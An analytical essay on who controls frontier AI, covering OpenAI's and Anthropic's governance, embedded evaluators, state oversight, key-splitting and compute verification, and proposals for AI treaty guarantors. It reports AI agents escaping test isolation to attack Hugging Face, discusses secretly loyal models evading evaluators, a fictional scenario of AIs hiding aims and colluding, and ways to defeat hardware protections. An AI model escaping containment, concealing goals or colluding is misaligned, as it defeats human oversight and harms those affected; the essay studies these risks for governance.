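Control of frontier AI has widened only a little, if we count only people with real power to make decisions. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust have formal powers that managers cannot overrule. Most other outsiders can only observe, advise or go to court. The boards, the trust and the founders' group at OpenAI and Anthropic have at most 28 members in total, none of them elected by the public.

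### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls the company that makes ChatGPT. Its present powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds.

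The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, he also said that nobody had pushed back. So the veto is more than a formality, but delays that management accepted are little evidence of what would happen if management resisted.

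*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that at OpenAI, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, the chief executive, or his delegate judges whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the committee steps in to change it.

The committee also has to know that something is wrong. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a test, attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The coalition Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no evidence that they had their own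 staff for this work. The model had not been released, so a committee that reviewed models only at release would have been too late to prevent the attack.

The Foundation's power over the company's board is weaker than it sounds, because the two boards have nearly the same members. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also company directors. If the Foundation voted on whether to remove the company's board, those nine would be voting on themselves. They could still act against a single colleague, but they are unlikely to oppose a course that most of them have chosen.

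The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second separate director. Christiano can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also advises the federal body that tests frontier models, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

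The other recent arrivals were David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported their appointment in July. Each joined both boards and runs a company that buys from OpenAI. They may be excellent directors, but they add little protection if the danger is that OpenAI puts its business first.

OpenAI's shareholders also have some power. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can dismiss the company's directors, though shareholders other than the OpenAI Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The Foundation held 26% of the company in October 2025. If votes were proportional to ownership and the Foundation opposed a dismissal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. The Foundation would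 then choose the replacement. Investors therefore have little chance of taking over the board this way, but they could remove a director if nearly all of them agreed.

### The dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI's board had even more formal power in 2023, when the non-profit managed the business directly and shareholders could not dismiss its directors. The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

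On Friday 17 November, the other four board members dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave few details. Brockman lost his position as chair and resigned from the company. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to take Altman back, but on Sunday night it appointed its second interim chief executive in three days.

On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to their colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. By late Tuesday, Altman had a deal to return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat. Stokel-Walker reports that a later review found the dismissal was caused by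 a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety.

The board had the legal right to act as it did, but it could not run OpenAI without the staff. The letter worked much like the broadcast in Singh's account of coups, because each employee could see how many others had signed. Microsoft's offer also meant that they would lose little by leaving. In Myerson's terms, the employees were the captains, and the board was a court that included hardly any of them.

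OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost many of them a fortune, so it would be too generous to describe this as a larger group checking a smaller one. Their position resembled that of the Soviet officials who saved Khrushchev in 1957. The episode doesn't prove that a board can never dismiss a popular chief executive, because a board that explained its reasons or secured Microsoft's support beforehand might have won.

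The same dispute could end differently once AI systems do most of the research, because a threat by seven hundred employees to resign would matter much less. The board's decision would probably stand if it controlled access to the systems, but if the chief executive controlled access, he could ignore both the board and the staff.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic divides formal power between two groups. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints and removes four of the company's seven directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust started with one of five seats and was to reach three. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are meant to keep the five trustees free of any financial interest in the company. That should make it easier for them to block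 a profitable plan, since they would not lose money by doing so.

Anthropic's seven founders hold the rest of the power. When the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, a single special share gave the founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose recent listing concentrated power in Musk alone.

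Formally, the trust has more power than the founders, because its four directors can outvote their three. But the two groups have not yet been in open conflict, and after what happened at OpenAI, the engineers could plausibly side with the people who hired them. The founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. Frazier also found nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires managers to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

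The founders also have a say in choosing future directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock-exchange rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee. A separate board committee on safety and risk consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

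Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so outside shareholders can make proposals at annual meetings but cannot pass them against his wishes. For years, activists used these meetings to raise concerns about children's safety, and Meta resisted. In August 2026, The Straits Times reports, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue. The activists had been able to raise the problem every year, but legal pressure made it expensive for Meta to ignore.

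### Anthropic and the Department of War

A company's power to refuse can also matter outside the company. Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the US military on terms that prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a few days to agree.

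Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. Anthropic sued in March, and courts differed over whether to suspend the government's measures while the cases continued.

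Anthropic had a formal right to set terms for its customers, and it kept Claude out of the uses it objected to. But it could not veto what the military did, because the government could buy from another company. When several companies have similar systems, a customer needs only one of them to agree. Similarly, when Nixon's attorney general refused to fire the Watergate special prosecutor, Nixon needed only one other official who would do it.

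Still, the government's choice lost it a supplier it had wanted to keep. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) reports that by July a federal programme to protect critical infrastructure was using Anthropic's Mythos model. The government would have had no reason to go back to Anthropic's models if it could easily do without them.

People who distrust concentrated power can reasonably disagree about who was right. An elected government has a better claim than a private company to decide how an army fights, and a supplier that can overrule the government holds power that no voter gave it. But the law permits many forms of surveillance that were once impractical because they required too many people, and a company whose AI can do that work may be the last party able to refuse. Stead and Hobbs treat the dispute as a warning of how AI could concentrate power.

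OpenAI's safety committee is a second body that might have reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee had any say in it. If the committee's authority over "safety and security" covers only technical accidents, it would not include the uses that Anthropic refused, which are closer to what this safeguard is supposed to prevent.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

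Outside testers used to see a model shortly before its release, when the company's staff had already made most of the decisions about it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

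In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators on roughly these terms, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether models do so in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

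The evaluators have less access than employees do. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

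OpenAI also has some control over what Apollo publishes. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

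None of these evaluators can stop a training run, but they can make it harder for the company to hide a problem from people who can, such as the safety committee or a court. This is valuable, given how late OpenAI understood its own agents' behaviour. However, Apollo is looking for models that disobey their developers, and a model that an executive had made secretly loyal to himself would obey him. The people most likely to notice the secret loyalty would be employees whom Apollo cannot freely interview.

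### What governments can require

OpenAI said the evaluations also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord, which industry executives signed in September, has therefore helped produce some outside scrutiny. But it is voluntary and leaves audits to the companies' own boards, so it does not widen the group that makes decisions about frontier AI.

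The California Attorney General secured firmer rights over OpenAI's structure. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new corporate mission or a loss of its power to appoint directors, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's attorney general also reports having a right to advance notice of significant governance changes (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). These rights guard against unannounced changes to the rules, but they don't give either official a vote on what OpenAI trains or releases.

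California also has a frontier AI safety law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish a safety framework and penalizes them for breaking it. Because developers write their own frameworks, they have a lot of influence over what the state enforces. In May 2026, OpenAI published a new framework under SB 53, which Not For Private Gain considers weaker than the company's Preparedness Framework, its existing public policy on when a model is safe to release. The Preparedness Framework calls for stopping further development when a model reaches a critical level of dangerous capability, but the new framework omits this and mostly covers models in use outside the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom after the Hugging Face attack to strengthen the law with independent audits and shutdown controls.

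Courts may matter more than any agreed procedure. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its evaluators, California's attorney general sued it for failing to contain experimental systems. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that OpenAI disputes the allegations. In October, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents. A lawsuit can be costly for a company, but it usually starts after the harm, and the court rules on whether the company broke the law, not on whether its decision was wise.

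The federal government can act much faster when it wants to. According to Görgen, an executive order in June 2026 took a frontier model off the world market and scheduled a process for reviewing other models before their release to trusted partners. He cites an analyst who called the result an involuntary system of prior licensing. Congress did not vote on any of it. So the clearest example of an outsider blocking a company in 2026 moved a decision from the company's chief executive to the president, without increasing the number of people who decide.

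Other countries had no part in that decision. In July, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization to work on global rules with more attention to poorer countries. It may give its members a common voice, but its founding does not let them stop an American company from training a model.

### Who gets the most capable models

Developers now withhold some models, or some of the models' abilities, from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations that build or defend widely used software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI later classed its model Astra as a critical hacking risk and gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. The federal infrastructure programme that Görgen describes also uses such models. The Treasury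 runs it with the Department of Defense and the national cybersecurity agency.

The argument for such limits is that they give defenders time to repair their software before attackers can exploit it. If attackers need ten days to turn a new model into working attacks and defenders need 60 to make repairs, an immediate public release leaves everyone exposed for 50 days. Giving defenders the model two months earlier closes that gap. Limiting access also keeps a dangerous tool from the few people among millions of users who would misuse it, a risk that grows with every party able to act alone.

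When a model's release is restricted, someone has to choose who gets access, and so far that has mostly been the developer or the White House. Large, influential firms tend to be the obvious choices because they run widely used software. A hospital in a small country gets the software fixes these firms make but cannot check for itself what else the model can do. Restricted release also creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. It makes the government less independent of the developer, because an agency that depends on privileged access has a reason to protect its supplier.

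The case for restricting access to an AI model is strongest when the restriction gives defenders a short head start on a specific danger, such as software flaws they can repair. The case weakens as the delay gets longer. A permanent list of trusted users would in effect be a group of decision-makers chosen by the companies they might need to restrain.

Even the leading developers know little about each other's work. Asked in November whether Anthropic's development was safe, Altman said, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." Companies that know so little about each other can hardly check each other except by competing. Sharma and Monalisa write that under such competition, a firm may see the danger of going too fast and still conclude that it can't slow down because a rival won't.

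### What experts and the public expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026 how AI would affect world order by 2035. It emailed the survey to its members and to a network of foreign policy institutes. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Among respondents who gave their details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older, so the results describe one professional circle rather than experts in general.

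Respondents split over who would be able to build the most advanced systems. On a scale from two or three developers to dozens, 46% expected this ability to be concentrated and 54% expected it to spread. Only 10% chose a score near the middle. The split partly followed age, with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. If the three main age groups had been the same size, about 49% would have expected concentration, effectively a tie.

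The experts surveyed agreed much more about governance. More than 80% expected rules to be more fragmented than coherent across countries, and 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping up with AI. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, also report that 75% expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over governments. A plurality considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding global rules. Such an agreement would widen control to two governments, but most countries would still have no say.

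Some answers suggest that experts see a conflict between safety and wide control. More than 70% thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, but 43% thought it would also concentrate the ability to build frontier AI. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents may have been thinking of the arms control treaties that limited how many countries had nuclear weapons.

These are all predictions, so they don't show who the respondents want to make the decisions. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers came closer to that question with a four-sentence statement, *We Must Act Now*, which called on governments and industry to build institutions that would steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them. The signatories included executives of frontier AI companies and 16 Nobel laureates. Görgen objects that the statement assigned no specific duties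 and did not say who would control the institutions. Executives could therefore sign it without giving up any power.

In a March 2026 poll that Brandt and Segal cite, 74% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. People who hold that view can still disagree about whether the president, Congress, the courts or an international body should be able to stop a company from training a model.

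## What strong coordination would require

Each member of a wide group has a small share to lose and a great deal to gain by seizing everything, and a promise not to try is unreliable once a member is strong enough to break it. Strong coordination would let members make binding commitments, detect breaches in time, and either block them or punish them enough that they bring no gain. A group that controlled advanced AI would also need to stop any member from using the systems alone and bind people who join later, while still deciding quickly. Cryptographers solved part of this problem decades ago, but most of the other tools are prototypes or proposals.

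### Dividing a key among members

A group can keep any single member from unlocking an AI model alone by encrypting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and dividing the key among the members. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key so that, for example, any three of five members can recover it, but two cannot learn anything about it from their shares.

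The method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line and three to determine a parabola. Suppose the key is the number 42.

1. A computer picks two random numbers, say 5 and 3, and forms the curve y = 42 + 5x + 3x². At x = 0, the height of the curve is the key.
2. The computer gives each member one point on the curve: (1, 50), (2, 64), (3, 84), (4, 110) or (5, 142). It then erases the key and the curve.
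3. Any three members can pool their points and work out the curve. The first three, for instance, calculate 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42.
4. Two members can fit a curve through their points for any key at all, so they cannot tell which key is right.

Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainders after division by a large prime, so that two members cannot rule out any possible key. The technique is well established. For example, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system, protects a backup key by splitting it among seven people, any five of whom can restore it.

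The harder choice is how many members must agree. If any k of n members can together use the system, any n − k + 1 can block it by refusing. The table assumes that each of five members has a 0.3 probability of joining in a misuse and a 0.1 probability of being absent or unwilling when the group urgently needs to act.

| Keys needed | Members who can block | Chance of misuse | Chance that a necessary action fails |
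|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 16% | 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 3% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.2% | 41% |

Requiring more members to approve an act guards better against misuse, but it also means that fewer members are needed to block everything, and a rival may have bribed one of them. A group could reduce this trade-off by setting different thresholds for different acts. It might require four members to approve a change to the model's instructions but only two to pause the system, since a needless pause usually does less harm than a hidden change.

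Dividing the key is also an imperfect way to bind future members. When someone leaves, the others can draw a new curve through 42 and hand out new points. But any three people who kept their old points can still recover the key. To prevent this, the group would have to encrypt the weights again with a different key and make sure nobody had saved the old encrypted file.

### A copied model needs no key

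The encryption key protects the weights only while they are stored. A computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who copies them while they are decrypted doesn't need the key. A model with two trillion one-byte weights would fit on a two-terabyte drive, which a technician could carry out in a pocket. Three honest keyholders might approve a legitimate task and give a thief the chance to copy the weights.

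Some processors can decrypt data only inside protected memory and run only approved programs. With such chips, members could approve each large job by digital signature without anyone handling the unencrypted weights. This protection is weakest against whoever physically controls the machine. In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from the protected modes of recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the member hosting the data centre would have every day.

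Anyone who steals a model would need a great many chips to use it in place of an army or a civil service. A member with that many chips might not need to steal a model, because it could train its own in secret. So a group that divides its keys among its members also has to know what those members use their other computers for.

### Checking what computers are doing

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check large training runs. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on, and the developer keeps a log of the data and settings it used. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and rerun short stretches of the training described in the log. If the results do not match the fingerprints, the log is false.

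Random sampling makes it practical to inspect how developers use their chips. If a developer uses 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden project, inspectors who examine 300 of the declared chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one used for that project. Sampling would miss any chips the developer never declared, so inspectors also need records of who bought every advanced chip.

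A small hidden stock of chips may not matter at first. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then 10,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years to train it. But if better algorithms cut the requirement by a factor of three each year, as they have in recent years, the same chips could train the model in under eleven months if they started two years later. A limit on computing power therefore has to become stricter over time, and inspectors have to look for ever smaller clusters.

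Checking what an AI was trained to do is harder. A count of operations does not distinguish a medical model from one with a secret loyalty. Rerunning the training would show inspectors the data, and access to the data helped auditors find the planted aim in the test by Marks and colleagues. But no company wants to show its data to a competitor's inspectors. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests a trusted AI intermediary that examines sensitive material and cannot reveal it to the other side. It might report only whether the developer had kept the agreement. Both sides would first have to check that nobody had tampered with the intermediary, which is a smaller version of the same problem.

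*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a detailed 2025 assessment by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, gave cautious grounds for hope. It identified six largely independent ways for states to check each other: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. A state that cheated would have to defeat all six. But many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been tested against a determined opponent.

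The position in late 2026 was not much better, even among companies in one country. On 30 November, OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It proposed basing shared limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its own figures. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Published figures would let outsiders follow a company's progress, but the company could hold back its best model or train it on the test text. Inspectors would need to run the test themselves on text the company had never seen.

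Weapons treaties have a mixed record. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, calls verification a weak point of nuclear arms control. He quotes Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever held back a technology that the United States wanted and could develop. Tomasik also notes successful bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. These bans offer limited encouragement, since few armies thought that giving up blinding lasers would make them lose a war.

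Inspection and response also have to be quick. If inspectors visit every 90 days and members then take 30 days to agree on a response, a breach that begins just after a visit could continue for 120 days. Davidson thinks automated research might achieve three years' progress in about that time. Devices that report continuously would shorten the delay in detecting a breach, but members would have to shorten the delay in responding by deciding in advance what they will do.

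### Making a breach fail or not pay

Members could each leave a deposit, which they forfeit if they cheat. Forethought sketches an automated version in which an AI adjudicator hears the dispute and releases money from an escrow account, with heavier penalties for repeated offences. A deposit works if

chance of detection × deposit > chance of escape × gain from cheating

If cheating would bring in $10 billion and inspectors catch 80% of cheats, a forfeited deposit of $2.5 billion is just enough to offset the expected gain. If they catch half, the deposit must be $10 billion. But no deposit is large enough when the gain is permanent control of everything, and a member with a decisive lead could take its money back. The group therefore needs a way to make such an attempt fail.

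Rival states might restrain one another through sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that openly seeks a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke attacks on its data centres (recounted in Common Dreams, *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, 2026). They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". A rival could first hack a training run to spoil it quietly, then use missiles if that failed. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to destroy whatever it built.

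The main attraction of sabotage is that it requires no treaty or trust. But each side must be able to detect the other's progress, including algorithmic improvements that leave little visible evidence, and judge correctly when a project has become dangerous. A government could act too late if it waited for certainty, or start a war over a harmless project if it acted on suspicion.

The threat of sabotage is also available only to states that can carry it out. The United States and China might restrain each other this way, but Kenya or Portugal could not restrain either. The threat would not protect the public if the states capable of sabotage agreed to dominate everyone else. It could keep one of two or three leading powers from taking sole control, but it gives them little reason to share power with another state.

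### Separate systems or a joint one

Members could keep separate AI systems and regulate them by treaty, or they could build one system together. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares these options as ways to prevent war between AI systems. Even two systems that faithfully serve their owners could fail to reach a bargain and fight a ruinous war, just as the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in 1962 though both dreaded it.

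Two systems can fail to agree on how to divide a prize because more than one division may be reasonable. One might consider equal shares fair, while the other considers it fair to choose whichever division creates the most total value. If each has a policy of rejecting offers it considers unfair, to avoid being exploited, neither will give way. Greater intelligence does not resolve the disagreement, because any principle for choosing between the two ideas of fairness would itself favour one side.

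People from different backgrounds disagree in a similar way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The article cites research in which average offers were usually 42% to 48% among Western students but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. AI systems that different companies train separately may likewise acquire incompatible habits.

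Developers who keep separate systems could train them together or agree on how the systems should bargain. Such an agreement would largely enforce itself, since no developer gains if the systems clash. But this is true only of agreements to make systems compatible. A treaty that limits computing power would still need inspectors and penalties, because a member would gain by secretly exceeding the limit.

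A joint system removes bargaining between AI systems. It is also harder to back out of, because a member that leaves has no system of its own. But the members have to agree on what the system should do, and the cost of running the organisation rises quickly as more of them join. The Center on Long-Term Risk article tentatively prefers a joint system, particularly in a close race, but it identifies no case in which rivals merged their projects to solve a coordination problem. Countries collaborated on CERN and the Concorde airliner mainly because the projects were expensive.

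For a wide group, the choice between separate AI systems and a joint project also depends on what a traitor could take. Someone who captured one of five separate systems would still face the other four, while someone who captured the only system would face no rival. A joint project would therefore depend almost entirely on divided keys and secure buildings, and a single theft could expose their weaknesses.

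### The Intelsat model

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Forethought, offers the satellite organisation Intelsat as a working precedent. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded it in 1964 to carry telephone calls and television between continents. The United States had the rockets and most of the expertise, but an international network was useful only if other countries built ground stations and joined.

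Intelsat's members voted roughly in proportion to their investment, which at first gave the United States about 61% of the vote. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, when Intelsat had about 80 members, capped any one member's vote at 40%. Important decisions then needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the vote, or almost the whole board regardless of their share of the vote. The United States could normally still block a decision, but it could no longer make one alone, and nearly all the other governors together could overrule it.

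Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes give up a majority in stages, and that an organisation with many members can still make decisions. The country that is ahead in AI could start a similar project, sell shares to others and reduce its own share of the vote on a fixed timetable. Members would get access to the system's services but no copy of its weights.

The comparison with Intelsat is weakest for the most dangerous AI systems. A telephone satellite could not help its operator conquer the other members. The United States also needed its partners' money and customers, whereas a country whose AI could do most work by itself might need neither. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for decades and helped set up a rival network, so Intelsat is of little help in working out how to include the main competitor.

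### Deciding quickly with AI's help

Forethought's sketches include an AI facilitator for groups of 3 to 300 people. It interviews every member privately, maps where they agree and disagree, then proposes a decision and revises it until it has broad support. If 300 members each need ten minutes to explain their views, one human chair would need 50 hours, while an AI system could hold all the conversations at once. Researchers built an early version, the Habermas Machine, in 2024. Forethought considers facilitation fairly feasible with existing technology, provided members cannot manipulate the system by lying to it or hiding instructions in their answers.

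On more contentious matters, each member could send an AI delegate that has been given the member's goals. The delegates would negotiate through a neutral mediator, which could use each side's confidential information to search for a deal without revealing it to the others. This could find trades that human diplomats miss, but mathematical results on bargaining show that members would sometimes still gain by misleading the mediator. Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation is not possible today, and that an adjudicator whose fairness everyone could verify is not possible either.

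These tools would help a faction as readily as a whole group. Forethought warns that confidential coordination could enable price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots. A plotter who now has to sound out forty generals one at a time, risking exposure with each conversation, could have delegates ask them all and reveal nothing unless enough agreed to join. In Agranov and Tergiman's voting experiment, private messages made divisions more unequal. A group might therefore want to adopt the facilitator long before it permits the confidential matchmaker.

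Rules can also slow events down to give people time to decide. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the legislation included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A council that needs a month to decide could do so before the wait ended, but it would be no help if a company ignored the wait.

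### AI as the guarantor of a treaty

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, suggests that suitably trained AI could keep promises that people cannot. The United States and China might agree to respect each other's independence forever, for example, and rely on AI to enforce the agreement. A guarantor like this would solve the commitment problem and bind future members too, as long as nobody could retrain it.

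*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the same organisation published in April 2025, explores this idea in one of its two endings, where an American system called Safer-4 obeys an Oversight Committee of about ten officials and company leaders. By July 2028, Safer-4 has negotiated a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart and put it into effect. The committee could have objected, but after every earlier objection the AI had patiently explained why the members were wrong, and they had agreed.

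*Types of Handoff to AIs* compares this committee to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king has the legal authority, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war would learn more by studying the vizier. A committee of a hundred would probably have approved the same treaty, unless some members had other sources of advice and enough time to use them.

In the scenario's other ending, the two countries' AI systems make a treaty with each other and design a shared successor that is supposed to keep the peace. The humans celebrate the treaty, but both systems have been hiding aims of their own, and the successor serves those aims. Although the scenario is fiction, it shows that the signatories would have to check whether the system guaranteeing the treaty is loyal to the treaty, to one of them, or to neither.

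### The dispute over "handoverism"

An AI powerful enough to enforce a treaty between the United States and China might also be powerful enough to rule both countries. In late 2026, critics began using the term "handoverism" for the view that people should let AI take charge, and leading companies argued publicly about who held that view.

Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI would replace humans as the main force in society. He said people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to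 superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once machines prevent more deaths than people do, keeping people in control becomes hard to defend.

Amodei rejected the report the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished AI that governs from AI that carries out a task, such as designing a drug. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic's competitors had an interest in the story. The blogger thezvi found that Amodei's answer matched his earlier public statements, but wondered what democratic control of such systems would mean in practice.

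Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for giving AI most high-stakes decisions once it is aligned, coherent and well tested. The AI's values should shift as it reflects. This would be awkward if the AI were the guarantor of a treaty, because the parties would have agreed to be bound by the values it had when they signed. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even optimistic visions of a handover leave little room for people to govern themselves.

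Defenders of an AI guarantor can reply that it need not decide very much. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust, which means an AI could take over if it chose to, from handing over decisions, which means people in practice do whatever it recommends. A treaty guarantor needs the trust. People could still write the terms, just as they write the laws for a police force that can overpower most citizens. The AI would only block forbidden training runs or cut off a cheat's computers.

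This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Treaties contain vague words, and whoever interprets those words makes decisions. A guarantor that controlled data centres would be harder to dismiss than a police chief. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI might give control back, for instance if it concluded the handover had been a mistake. But people would then regain control only because the AI allowed it. Several guarantors from different developers, with different training, would be safer if each could stop a breach and none could act alone. They could still fail together if they shared a hidden flaw.

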